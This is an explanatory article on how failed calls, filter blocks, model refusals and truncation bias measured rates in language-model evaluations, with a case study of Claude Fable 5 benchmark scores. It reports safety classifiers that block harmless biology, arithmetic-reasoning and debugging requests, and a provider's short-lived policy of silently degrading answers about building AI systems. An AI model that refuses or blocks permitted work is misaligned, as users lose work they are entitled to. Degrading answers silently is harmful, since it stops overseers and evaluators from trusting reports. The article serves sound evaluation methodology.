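# Handling failed calls, refusals and truncated responses without biasing experimental results

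## How model calls fail and how missing answers bias a measured rate

In much of the research on how language models behave, a researcher writes a set of prompts and a program sends each one to a model through the provider's application programming interface (API). A scoring step then turns every reply into a data point, such as correct or incorrect, or compliant or not. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of questions that a model got right. A *call* is one request and whatever comes back.

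Some model calls return nothing that can be scored, because the connection drops, a safety filter stops the reply, the model declines, or the text breaks off before the answer. The researcher can leave these calls out, which gives a *complete-case analysis*, a result computed from usable answers only. They can also count each one as a wrong answer, or as the behaviour not occurring, which is *missing-as-failure scoring*, or they can send the request again. Any of these choices can change the measured rate, sometimes by more than the effect under study. Survey researchers have long had the same problem with people who don't return questionnaires, and most of the vocabulary for missing answers comes from statistics.

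Lost calls bias a measured rate when their answers would have differed, on average, from those of the calls that succeeded. The number of lost calls is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias. A study can lose 30% of its calls to an unreliable network and still report the right rate, while a study that loses under 8%, mostly to a filter, can report a rate about a quarter too low.

### Where calls go missing

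A model call can fail before it produces an answer. The researcher's program may fail to connect to the provider or may stop waiting for a response. Google has an error code, 499, for a program that closes the connection before the API has finished, for instance because of its own time limit. The provider may also reject a request that arrives, with code 429 for too many requests, 503 for an overload or 400 for a malformed request. Other errors can depend on the length of the input. Google gives a prompt too large to process in time as an example cause of code 504, a missed deadline, and an overlong input as an example cause of code 500, an unexpected internal error. In a study that compares long documents with short ones, these errors would affect the long documents more, so the missing answers would not be random.

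Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run classifiers, separate from the model, that can stop a request or a reply. This is a *filter block*. In a *refusal*, the model itself runs and declines the request in its own text. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Anthropic's API labels filter blocks "refusal". Besides harmful content, the block codes in the Interactions API, the newer of Google's two interfaces for its Gemini models, cover copyright restrictions, sensitive personal information, forbidden terms and unsupported languages. So a study that asks the same harmless questions in twenty languages could lose some of its answers to a filter.

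If the model does run, it writes until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Stopping at the limit is called *truncation*. For models that reason before they answer, the hidden reasoning counts toward the same limit, and OpenAI warns that they may reach it before producing any visible text. The researcher then pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI advises reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first experimenting with these models, far more than a one-letter answer alone would need.

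Blank replies have other causes too. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* describes replies from its Claude models that are two or three tokens long and have no content, but carry the same marker as a normal finished answer. They occur mostly after the model has used a tool, when the layout of the conversation suggests that its turn is already over.

Finally, an answer can be lost on the researcher's own machine, when a complete reply arrives but the scoring program can't parse it. The reply may be a paragraph comparing two options instead of a letter from A to D, or its structured data may be missing a bracket. Many scoring programs mark such a reply as wrong without reporting the parsing failure.

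A call's *failure category* is the recorded reason it produced no usable answer. Recording the specific reason is useful because whether a copyright filter blocks a response depends much more on what the answer would have been than whether an overload occurs.

### Failures that arrive as successes

Web services report the outcome of each request with a status code, where 200 means success, 400 to 499 means a problem with the request, and 500 or above means a server fault. Monitoring a study by counting codes of 400 or above misses most problems that occur after the model starts writing, and some that occur before.

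At Anthropic, a failed request returns an error code, and a successful one returns a response with a `stop_reason` field, which gives the reason why generation ended. (OpenAI and Google use the name "finish reason" for the equivalent field in some of their interfaces.) The field has seven possible values:

- `end_turn`: the model finished by itself.
- `stop_sequence`: the output reached a string that the researcher had chosen as an end marker.
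- `max_tokens`: truncation at the limit set in the request.
- `model_context_window_exceeded`: truncation at the model's total capacity for text.
- `tool_use`: the model has called a tool and the turn is still in progress.
- `pause_turn`: the turn has used up its allowance of server-side tool steps, ten by default, and can continue.
- `refusal`: a filter block.

All seven arrive as successful responses, though only `end_turn` and `stop_sequence` normally mark a finished answer. Anthropic's sample code for reading a reply returns an empty string when it finds no text. That is reasonable in a chat application, but a researcher who copies the code into a benchmark will pass the empty string to the scorer.

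Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three ways the API responds when Claude does not answer a request. If a classifier intervenes while the reply is arriving, the API returns the `refusal` stop reason. If the input fails a validation check, such as the one for copyright, the API returns a 400 error. If the model itself declines, the API returns ordinary text, and no field distinguishes it from an answer. A program that counts errors will find only the 400s. A person or a second classifier has to read the replies to find refusals written as text.

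Anthropic warns developers that monitoring only error rates will miss filter blocks. Its batch service, for example, returns a blocked request with the result `succeeded`. The sample block in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has status 200 and an empty list instead of text, while the sample for streamed replies contains some text produced before the classifier intervened. A scorer that doesn't check for blocks might record the empty reply as unreadable and the partial one as a short wrong answer. In Managed Agents, another Anthropic product, a blocked turn can have the type `end_turn`, so a program must also check a second field.

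A block also leads to further blocks if the conversation continues unchanged, so Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or to clear the history. If a ten-turn conversation is blocked at turn three, the experiment also loses the remaining seven turns, unless the researcher edits the conversation, which slightly changes what is being measured.

In OpenAI's Responses API, a reply that stops early has the status `incomplete` and a reason, which OpenAI lists as `max_output_tokens`, `content_filter`, or one of two rarer values. Refusals by the model have their own content type, which makes them easier to count than in Anthropic's API, though it is still prudent to read a sample of ordinary replies. The older Chat Completions API uses the finish reasons `length` for truncation and `content_filter` for blocked content.

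These fields can be wrong. In September 2025, users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens* reported that GPT-5 replies cut off by the token limit had an empty `incomplete_details` field, which is meant to record the truncation. The smaller GPT-5 mini filled in the field correctly. Comparing the number of output tokens with the limit would have revealed the truncation in both models.

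Whether a blocked request counts as a success or an error depends partly on interface design, and Google's two interfaces treat it differently. In the older one, GenerateContent, a blocked request returns status 200 with the reason inside the response, according to a reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* says that if the filter stopped the prompt, the response contains no candidate replies and a `promptFeedback` field holds the reason. If the filter stopped the reply, the candidate has a finish reason such as `SAFETY` or `RECITATION`, and its content field is unset. In the newer Interactions API, the same kinds of block are error codes, listed on the same reference page as rate limits. A research group that moved from the old interface to the new one could therefore see its error count jump with no change in the model or the filters.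 Google instead gives truncated responses the status `incomplete`, defined as an interaction that has completed but contains incomplete results.

| Outcome | Anthropic, Messages | OpenAI, Responses | Google, GenerateContent | Google, Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answer | `end_turn` | `completed` | `STOP` | `completed` |
| Truncation | `max_tokens` | `incomplete`, reason `max_output_tokens` | `MAX_TOKENS` | `incomplete` |
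| Filter block | `refusal` | `incomplete`, reason `content_filter` | `promptFeedback`, or a finish reason such as `SAFETY` | error code such as `safety` |
| Refusal in the model's text | ordinary text | content type `refusal` | no separate value | no separate value |

Automatic retries can also hide real errors. According to Google's *Troubleshooting guide*, the company's Python library resends requests up to four times after transient faults. A log of only the library's final results therefore omits the failed attempts.

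### Missing-data mechanisms

Statisticians classify missing-data mechanisms by what the chance of losing an answer depends on. Suppose Y is what the answer would have been, X is everything on record about the call (such as its condition, topic, length and language), and R = 1 if the answer is usable. The mechanisms differ in how P(R = 1 | X, Y), the probability of a usable answer, depends on X and Y.

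Answers are *missing completely at random* if that probability is the same for every call. Suppose that a study sends its prompts in shuffled order and the network fails for ten minutes. Every prompt had the same chance of being sent during the outage, so the surviving answers are a smaller but fair sample. If the researcher had instead run one condition in the morning and the other in the afternoon, the outage would have removed answers from only one condition.

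Answers are *missing at random given what is recorded* if the probability that they are missing depends on X but, once X is fixed, not on Y. The usual short name, "missing at random", misleads most newcomers. Timeouts on long documents are a plausible case. For example, a model might have an error rate of 10% on 500 short documents and 30% on 500 long ones. All the short calls return usable answers, half the long ones time out, and within each length the timeouts are unrelated to errors. The researcher then sees 50 errors in 500 short documents and 75 in 250 long ones, which gives a rate of 125 in 750, or 16.7%. The true rate is 20%. Because length is recorded, the researcher can correct the estimate by computing the rate for each length and averaging the two, weighted by the planned numbers of calls. Inverse probability weighting generalises this correction by giving more weight to usable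 answers from kinds of calls that often fail.

Answers are *missing not at random* if the chance of losing one depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, Google's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* defines the `RECITATION` finish reason as a stop because the content potentially violates copyright. In a study of how often a model reproduces protected text, this filter would remove the replies the study is meant to count, and they could not be recovered from records of prompt length or topic.

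A researcher can't tell this last case from the milder ones by looking at the usable answers. If 76 of 1,000 calls are blank, the file looks the same whether 12 of the blanks would have shown the behaviour or 60. To identify the mechanism, the researcher needs information from outside the file, such as how the filter works or the results of a second run with the filter off.

The type of failure is also not enough to determine which missingness mechanism applies. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tested a statistical method for estimating models' abilities from incomplete tables of right and wrong answers, and simulated all three mechanisms. They classed latency, rate limits and safety refusals as "completely at random", on the ground that such failures are external. But their simulation of answers missing not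 at random is also meant to cover questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms. The second treatment of refusals is easier to defend, at least for real benchmarks, where refusals cluster on particular subjects, because a safety refusal, unlike an overload, usually depends on the content of the question.

The simulation by Qu and colleagues also shows that missing answers can inflate measured accuracy. They deleted all the wrong answers to a random selection of questions, so a complete-case analysis would report 100% accuracy on those questions. If half of all answers are right and a fifth of the questions are affected, the measured accuracy is 50 out of 90, or 55.6%, instead of 50%. Their method still recovered the ranking and the underlying scores well, while `mirt`, an established software package, failed to produce estimates. But they had generated the answers from the same kind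 of statistical model that the method fits, so the result is a best case for repairing such data.

### The bias of complete-case analysis

The size of the error follows from a line of algebra. Let *m* be the share of calls with missing answers, *A* the rate of the behaviour among the usable answers, and *M* the rate that the missing answers would have shown. The true rate *T* over all planned calls is the weighted average of the two:

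T = (1 − m)A + mM

A complete-case analysis reports *A*. Its bias is therefore

A − T = A − (1 − m)A − mM = m(A − M)

The bias is the share of answers missing times the answered mean minus the missing mean, with the subtraction done first. It is zero if nothing is missing or if the two means are equal. It is hard to calculate because nobody observes the missing mean, *M*.

This example uses invented numbers for the earlier study of protected text. The study makes 1,000 calls, and the model would copy protected text in 200 of them, a true rate of 20%. A reply with copied text has a 70% chance of reaching the results file, and any other reply has a 98% chance.

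| | Would show copying | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned calls | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Usable answers | 140 | 784 | 924 |
| Missing answers | 60 | 16 | 76 |

The complete-case rate is 140 out of 924, or 15.2%. This matches the formula, which multiplies the missing share (7.6%) by the answered mean (15.2%) minus the missing mean (60 out of 76, or 78.9%). The result is 0.076 × −0.638 = −0.048, a bias of −4.8 percentage points.

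Dropping the missing answers multiplies the true odds of the behaviour by the ratio of the two survival probabilities. Here the true odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and the ratio is 0.70 / 0.98, or 0.714. Their product is 0.179, which corresponds to a measured rate of 15.2%. For a given true rate, the bias depends only on this ratio. If both kinds of reply survived with probability 0.70, the study would lose 300 calls instead of 76 but would still measure the true rate of 20%.

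Missing-as-failure scoring is no more accurate here. It divides the 140 observed cases by all 1,000 calls, which gives 14.0%. Its bias is −mM, so it is correct only if none of the missing answers would have shown the behaviour, but in this example most of them would have.

The bias is a bigger problem when the study compares two conditions. Suppose a second condition uses the same model, with the same true rate of 20%, through a host with no copyright filter, so both kinds of reply survive with probability 0.98. Of the 980 usable answers, 196 are cases, exactly 20%. The measured rates differ by 4.8 points (15.2% against 20%) even though the model behaves identically in both conditions. A standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.006, which most journals would accept as evidence of an effect. Running ten times as many calls would make the false difference look more certain, because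 sampling error shrinks with more data and this bias does not. Scoring missing answers as failures widens the gap to 5.6 points (14.0% against 19.6%).

### Worst-case bounds

Even without knowing *M*, a researcher can ask how far the missing answers could move the result. *Worst-case bounds* are the lowest and highest results possible if the missing answers had all gone one way or the other. The lower bound treats every missing answer as an absence of the behaviour, and the upper bound treats every one as a case of it:

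(1 − m)A ≤ T ≤ (1 − m)A + m

In the filtered condition, the bounds are 140 and 216 out of 1,000, or 14.0% to 21.6%. They necessarily contain the true 20%, and the distance between them equals the share of answers missing. In the unfiltered condition, the bounds are 19.6% and 21.6%. The filtered rate could therefore be anywhere from 7.6 points below the unfiltered rate to 2.0 points above it. Because that range includes zero, the data do not establish, regardless of the p-value, that the model behaved differently in the two conditions.

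The bounds assume nothing about why answers are missing, so they can be wide. With 30% of the answers missing, they span 30 percentage points, and few findings hold across that whole range. The extremes, where every missing answer goes the same way, are far-fetched for network faults but much less so for a filter aimed at the behaviour being measured. In the example, 60 of the 76 missing answers would have shown copying, so the true rate is close to the upper bound. The bounds also exclude sampling error, which a researcher has to add.

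### The target quantity

So far we have called 20% "the true rate", which already assumes a choice about what to measure. The *target quantity* of a study is the exact rate it sets out to measure, including which calls belong in the denominator. A rule for missing answers can be right or wrong only once the study has defined this quantity.

Suppose technical faults cause the 2% loss that affects both kinds of reply, and the copyright filter causes the remaining losses. Of the 200 replies with copied text, the faults remove 4 and the filter removes 56. The faults also remove 16 of the other 800 replies.

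If a researcher wants to know how often the model reproduces protected text when nothing blocks its replies, the correct figure is 20%. The 56 blocked replies are then missing data, and either dropping them or scoring them as harmless gives the wrong rate.

A publisher's lawyer may want to know how often the product gives a user protected text. For that question, a blocked reply is an observed outcome, because the user asked and received nothing. Only the 20 technical losses are missing, and they are missing at random, so the right figure is 140 out of the other 980 calls, or 14.3%. Neither simple rule produces this figure, because the lawyer has to drop the technical faults but count the blocks as non-occurrences, which is possible only if the log kept the two apart. The 5.7-point gap between this figure and the unfiltered host's 20% is then a real effect of the filter.

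Of the 924 replies that reach users, 140 contain copied text, so the complete-case rate of 15.2% is correct as a measure of copying in those replies.

The same file of results thus yields 14.0%, 14.3% or 15.2%, depending on the rule, so a researcher who picks the rule after seeing the results can partly choose the finding. The same ambiguity arises when a filter blocks the first model and a second, the *fallback model*, answers instead. The file then looks complete, but some of the answers counted in the rate came from a different model.

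Refusals are harder to handle than filtered or truncated replies, because the missing answer may not be well defined. When a filter stops a reply halfway, or blocks the prompt before the model runs, the missing answer is the one the same model would have given with the filter off. When a reply is truncated, it is the one a higher token limit would have allowed. But a refusal is the model's finished output. To define what the model would have answered instead, the researcher has to specify a change, such as a different wording, system instruction or training, and each change may produce a different answer. In a study of whether models comply with harmful requests, a refusal counts as non-compliance, so nothing is missing. In a questionnaire about opinions, a researcher can treat a refusal as a response in its own right, or try to estimate the opinion the model would express under a stated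 change. Worst-case bounds over the refused questions also require a stated change, because without one the quantity they bound is undefined.

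## Benchmark scores of Claude Fable 5 when a safety filter blocked its answers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went on general sale with extra classifiers that blocked requests on certain subjects. A blocked request got either no answer or one from Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. The companies that publish benchmark scores had to decide what to record for a question Fable 5 hadn't answered. On one science test, that decision moved Fable 5's score by almost 38 points and its rank from 2nd to 94th.

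### How blocked requests got answers

The new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one. Anthropic set them to err on the side of blocking so that it could release the model sooner. At launch they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, but Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback.

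That percentage describes Anthropic's customers, and a benchmark can have a very different mix of subjects. ProgramBench is the extreme case. Its 200 tasks ask a model to reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled file, which looks a lot like the reverse engineering that hackers do. According to Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, the classifiers blocked all 200. Missing-as-failure scoring gives Fable 5 a result of 0%, and a complete-case analysis gives zero divided by zero. With fallback switched on, the score is entirely Opus 4.8's work but appears next to Fable 5's name. Worst-case bounds run from 0% to 100%. (The claim in the title, that Fable 5 still ranked first, is hard to credit, because the article gives no scoring rule under which a model with no answers could win.)

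Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the release, lists three ways of handling a blocked request, depending on how it reached Anthropic. In the company's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically and the user saw a notice. In the Messages API, the request came back blocked, with a category such as `cyber` or `bio`, unless the developer had switched on a fallback. In some other interfaces, the fallback was automatic and nobody could turn it off.

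Most evaluators used the API, but some ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which switched models automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators who saved only the answers couldn't tell which model wrote them.

The API gives more evidence of a fallback. The `model` field names the model that produced the reply, a `fallback` block in the content marks the handover, and the `usage.iterations` list has an entry for every attempt. Counting `fallback` blocks misses most of the diverted turns in a long conversation. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic sends its later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour, to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail. Those turns have no `fallback`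 block, since no model declined them. If a classifier intervenes at turn three of a twenty-turn task, Opus could write eighteen turns, only one of which would contain the block. The `model` field can also mislead a program that reads replies as they arrive, because it will already have named Fable if the classifier intervenes partway through a reply. An evaluator who can keep only one of these records should keep `usage.iterations`.

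Two models can also write parts of the same reply. If a classifier stops a streamed reply partway through, the fallback model continues from the partial text. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts from the beginning. So the same prompt, blocked at the same point, gives an answer written partly or entirely by Opus depending on whether streaming was on, which few people would think to report.

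Some tasks can still go unanswered with fallback switched on. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original block, so the number of unanswered tasks in a benchmark can vary with demand. Anthropic has since added a default mode that chooses the fallback model according to the category of the block, but some categories have no recommended fallback. One of these, `reasoning_extraction`, covers prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning, for instance in a scratchpad before the answer, as benchmark prompts have done for years. A safety classifier could therefore block answers on a school arithmetic test, and the fallback setting wouldn't recover them. The researcher would have to reword the prompt, which would slightly change the test.

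### Answers degraded without notice

At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful. Its methods included rewriting the prompt, shifting the model's internal activations and making small changes to its weights. Anthropic did not notify users when this happened. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

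Evaluators could not have identified the degraded answers from any log. Fable 5 had produced them, so the `model` field was correct and there was no fallback to record. The results file included them as usable answers, and the scorer recorded any wrong ones as ordinary mistakes. Every method for handling missing answers starts from a list of which answers are missing, and here that list would have been empty. The only way to find the effect would have been to run the same questions on a version without the safeguard and compare the scores, which outside evaluators with access only to Fable 5 couldn't do.

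The 0.03% figure is small, but like the 5% of sessions, it is a share of traffic, not of any one benchmark's questions. Anthropic aimed the safeguard at a narrow set of topics and expected it to leave most AI research unaffected. A benchmark about training large models would have focused on those topics.

The policy lasted about two days in its original form. After strong criticism, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology, and that the API would give a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's statement to the magazine WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. The change was a large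 improvement for anyone running experiments, because they could now detect and count the flagged requests. To check scores from before the change, an evaluator has to run the questions again.

### How evaluators scored the blocked tasks

The company Artificial Analysis ranks models on the Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. When a safety filter blocked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered instead, the company counted Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's. The blended score was 64.9, the highest on the Index at the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and 2% on the company's test of office work.

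A blended score measures the underlying model only loosely. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, with 9% of the tasks going to Opus 4.8. The underlying model's score could be as low as 44%, if Opus got all of those tasks right and Fable 5 would have got them all wrong, or as high as 62%, if the reverse is true. That range is 18 points wide, twice the share of blocked tasks, because the number of correct fallback answers is unknown. Publishing that number would halve the range. The low end is far-fetched, since it would put Fable 5 behind Opus 4.8, but the arithmetic alone doesn't rule it out.

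Artificial Analysis reported in September that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens for the next version, Fable 5.1. This figure can't be compared directly with the 8% for Fable 5, which is a share of tasks. A task that switches models near the end counts as a full fallback task but adds very few fallback tokens. Fable 5.1 also wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, which lowers the fallback share further if the fallback answers stayed the same length.

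Vals AI, which tests models on legal, financial, coding and academic tasks, published two sets of scores. The main set, described in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API was blocking so many questions on biology and cybersecurity. The other set counted every blocked task as a failure. *The Batch* compared the two sets. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when blocked tasks counted as failures.

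The two scores imply that the classifiers blocked between 37.62% and 44.44% of the test. The lower bound is the difference between the scores, which is the share that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a block. The upper bound is the share that Fable 5 did not answer correctly itself. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.38% of the test and got 55.56% right, so it was correct on at least 89% of the questions it answered. Its 94th place was due to the blocks and almost unrelated to its knowledge of science.

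The company's overall score, the Vals Index, fell only slightly, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% with blocks counted as failures. If the Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, GPQA Diamond can have at most 0.6% of the weight (0.22 divided by 37.62), so in practice it isn't part of the Index. A reader who checked only the Index would have concluded that the scoring rule didn't matter, which is about right for users who don't ask about science or security.

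Evaluators who don't choose a rule will usually get the harsher one. By default, Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), passes a blocked reply to the scorer, which typically gives it a zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that nobody can then tell the blocked reply from a genuine failure.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks from the University of California, Berkeley, separates the "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 handled alone, from those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, sometimes partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on the untouched tasks, 17.6% on the diverted ones and 22.0% overall. Agents' Last Exam also scores other models on the same untouched tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 23.8% on them, one point more than Fable 5, and 24.0% overall, two points more. Opus 4.8 got 15.8% on the untouched tasks.

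These figures are not quite consistent. *The Batch* says that Fable 5 declined about 35% of the tasks, but at that rate the weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% would be 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted only about 15%. Perhaps the evaluators used different sets of tasks for different figures. Until someone explains the gap, the comparison between models on tasks the safeguards did not affect is safer to use than the composite.

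Tessl, a company that sells tools for software agents, excluded the blocked tasks when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus averaged 92.0. Opus also completed 26 tasks that Fable 5 declined, under 3% of the total. If those 26 count as zeros for Fable 5, its average drops to 90.3. Opus would then lead if it averaged more than about 32 points on them, and it averaged 92 on the other tasks. So Fable 5 probably scores lower than Opus for anyone who wants all 943 tasks done. Readers can work this out because Tessl reported the number of excluded tasks and warned about the exclusion.

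The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, reported no score for Fable 5. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation declined to expose its private questions on those terms. The missing score therefore has nothing to do with how well Fable 5 would have done.

### Three success rates on SRE Bench

Vals AI used the same two rules for Fable 5.1 in September, this time with two fallback models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both scores for five results.

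| Benchmark | Fallback answers count | Fallback-assisted tasks count as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.21 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 points |
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.02 points |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | 0.96 points |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% | 0.84 points |

The effect is largest on SRE Bench. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. The benchmark has 262 tasks, and 195 of them were fallback-assisted (a fallback model did at least part of the work). Out of 262 tasks, 22.90% is 60 tasks and 10.69% is 28.

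| | Solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched tasks | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Fallback-assisted tasks | 32 | 163 | 195 |
| All tasks | 60 | 202 | 262 |

Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks that it did by itself, or 41.8%. Vals AI didn't publish this third rate.

The relevant figure for an engineering team that plans to use Fable 5.1 with both fallback models switched on is 22.9%, which is how often that setup produces a solution. With fallback off, the figure is 10.7%, give or take a few tasks where an agent might have retried and got through. The 41.8% is the success rate on tasks that the classifiers don't interrupt, so it suits a team whose work seldom triggers them.

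None of the three rates measures how often the underlying model would solve the 262 tasks if nothing blocked it. The untouched rate contains only Fable 5.1's own work, but it is a complete-case analysis with 74% of the cases missing, and the classifiers determined which ones were missing. Every extra step in a task gives the classifiers another chance to intervene, so the untouched tasks are probably shorter than the rest, and shorter tasks tend to be easier. That would make 41.8% too high. But Anthropic describes its Mythos-class models as exceptionally strong at cybersecurity, so if the classifiers removed the tasks that most resembled security work, 41.8% could be too low. The worst-case bounds for the underlying model run from 28 to 223 solved tasks, or 10.7% to 85.1%.

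The solve rate on the 195 fallback-assisted tasks (32 solved, or 16.4%) could be low because those tasks are harder or because the Opus models are weaker. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help to separate the two explanations. If it did equally well on the fallback-assisted and untouched tasks, the untouched tasks would look like a fair sample, at least in difficulty. A similar check is already possible for Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-5.5 did about as well on the untouched tasks as on the whole test (23.8% against 24.0%). This suggests that the safeguards there didn't remove especially hard or easy tasks.

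On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model works through a computer's command line, the same calculation matters much less. Only 23 of 267 tasks were fallback-assisted. Fable 5.1 solved 211 of the other 244, or 86.5%, and the bounds for the underlying model are 79.0% and 87.6%, a range most readers could accept. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of trials fell back to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own tests of the original Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench. The lower share in September may mean that the classifiers had improved, but the two groups may also have used different agent software, which alone can have a large effect.

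### Blocks by topic and by agent software

The best evidence on what triggers the classifiers comes from LatchBio, which makes software for biological data. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, LatchBio published results from 10,552 runs on its biology benchmarks. LatchBio calls every stopped run a refusal and infers from timing whether a classifier was responsible, so the counts may include some cases where the model itself declined.

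Refusals depended heavily on the topic. Fable 5.1 almost never completed tasks on pathogens, such as how viruses evade the immune system or how bacteria resist drugs. It also failed to complete many tasks that were less obviously dangerous, including interpreting human genetic variants that affect how a patient responds to a drug. But no run on laboratory species such as zebrafish and mice ended in a refusal, and tasks that involved writing data-processing code were rarely refused. Unless the evaluator counted the refusals, a benchmark score for "biology" would therefore mostly measure performance on laboratory species and data processing.

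Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on TxBench-PP, a therapeutics benchmark. LatchBio concluded that it couldn't properly compare the model's abilities with those of Opus 5, because so few tasks were left and they differed in difficulty. It instead described individual tasks in which Fable 5.1 avoided statistical mistakes that Opus 5 made. LatchBio picked these examples to illustrate improvement, so they can't show how often Fable 5.1 reasons better.

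The agent software, or harness, gives a model its instructions and tools and runs the commands it writes. LatchBio tried two harnesses, Claude Code and Pi. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. If refusals count as failures, the highest possible score on that benchmark is 50.7% in Pi and 83.2% in Claude Code. Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi on every benchmark that LatchBio tested. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on everything except biosecurity, so a researcher can't pick the harness with fewer blocks for one model and assume it will have fewer for all models.

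LatchBio doesn't explain the difference. The classifiers may be reacting to the harness's own text. Anthropic warns that wording in a system prompt or a tool description can trigger a `reasoning_extraction` block, whatever the user has asked. In that case, a model could lose answers because of text that isn't part of the benchmark.

On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost at once, which suggests that a classifier had rejected the prompt. On the other benchmarks, most came after the work had begun. The median run in this later group had already produced about 1,900 tokens and executed four commands, and 40% of these runs had opened a file in a format used for single-cell data. A researcher who removed prompts likely to cause a block in advance would have missed these cases, because the content that stopped the run may have been in the data.

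### The underlying model or the service users receive

Some evaluators have good reasons to score the underlying model. Those assessing how dangerous a model is need to know what it can do if an attacker gets past the filter or steals the weights, and those tracking AI progress want a score that doesn't change when a company adjusts a classifier. Replacing a blocked answer with a zero or an answer from Opus 4.8 isn't sensible for either purpose.

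By contrast, *The Batch* argues that evaluators should report what a developer can count on in practice, because a score without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. On this view, a block counts as an outcome, as it did for the publisher's lawyer in the copyright example, and so does an answer from a weaker model.

In its system card, Anthropic tests Mythos 5 to measure the model's capabilities and Fable 5 to reproduce an ordinary user's experience, and it labels which one it used. For its launch announcement, it also ran cybersecurity tests on Fable 5 with fallback turned off, and Fable 5 made no progress on them. That is the result Anthropic hoped to get from the filter, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of the model's hacking ability, because Anthropic considers the same weights the best in the world at hacking.

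Both the underlying model and the service customers receive are legitimate things to measure, but outsiders are much better placed to measure the service. Without access to Mythos 5, they can estimate the underlying model's score only where blocks are rare, as on Terminal-Bench, and can learn almost nothing about it where blocks are common, as on SRE Bench. A blended score is a good measure of the service for customers who switch fallback on, but it is misleading when a leaderboard presents it as the ability of a single model. Artificial Analysis now adds "Default Fallback" to the name of each Fable 5.1 entry, an easy change that removes most of the confusion. The same labels may soon matter for other models, since Anthropic's current Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models also have blocking classifiers.

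Choosing the service as the target also has a weakness, because the service changes. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after the launch and later restored it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested the model before and after. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on the company's software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points below the June result. Almost all of the loss was in tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score fell only 2 points on tasks that involve connecting pieces of software, and the score on a separate benchmark of professional services work stayed level, at 43.3% against 43.6%.

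Mercor attributes the fall to the new classifier, which sends more harmless debugging requests to Opus 4.8. The scores are consistent with this, since a general decline in the model would probably have lowered its scores on the other tasks too. A company that chose Fable 5 for debugging in June would have found it much less useful after the re-release, even though it had the same name and was still at the top of the same leaderboard.

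## Answers cut off at the token limit in tests of reasoning

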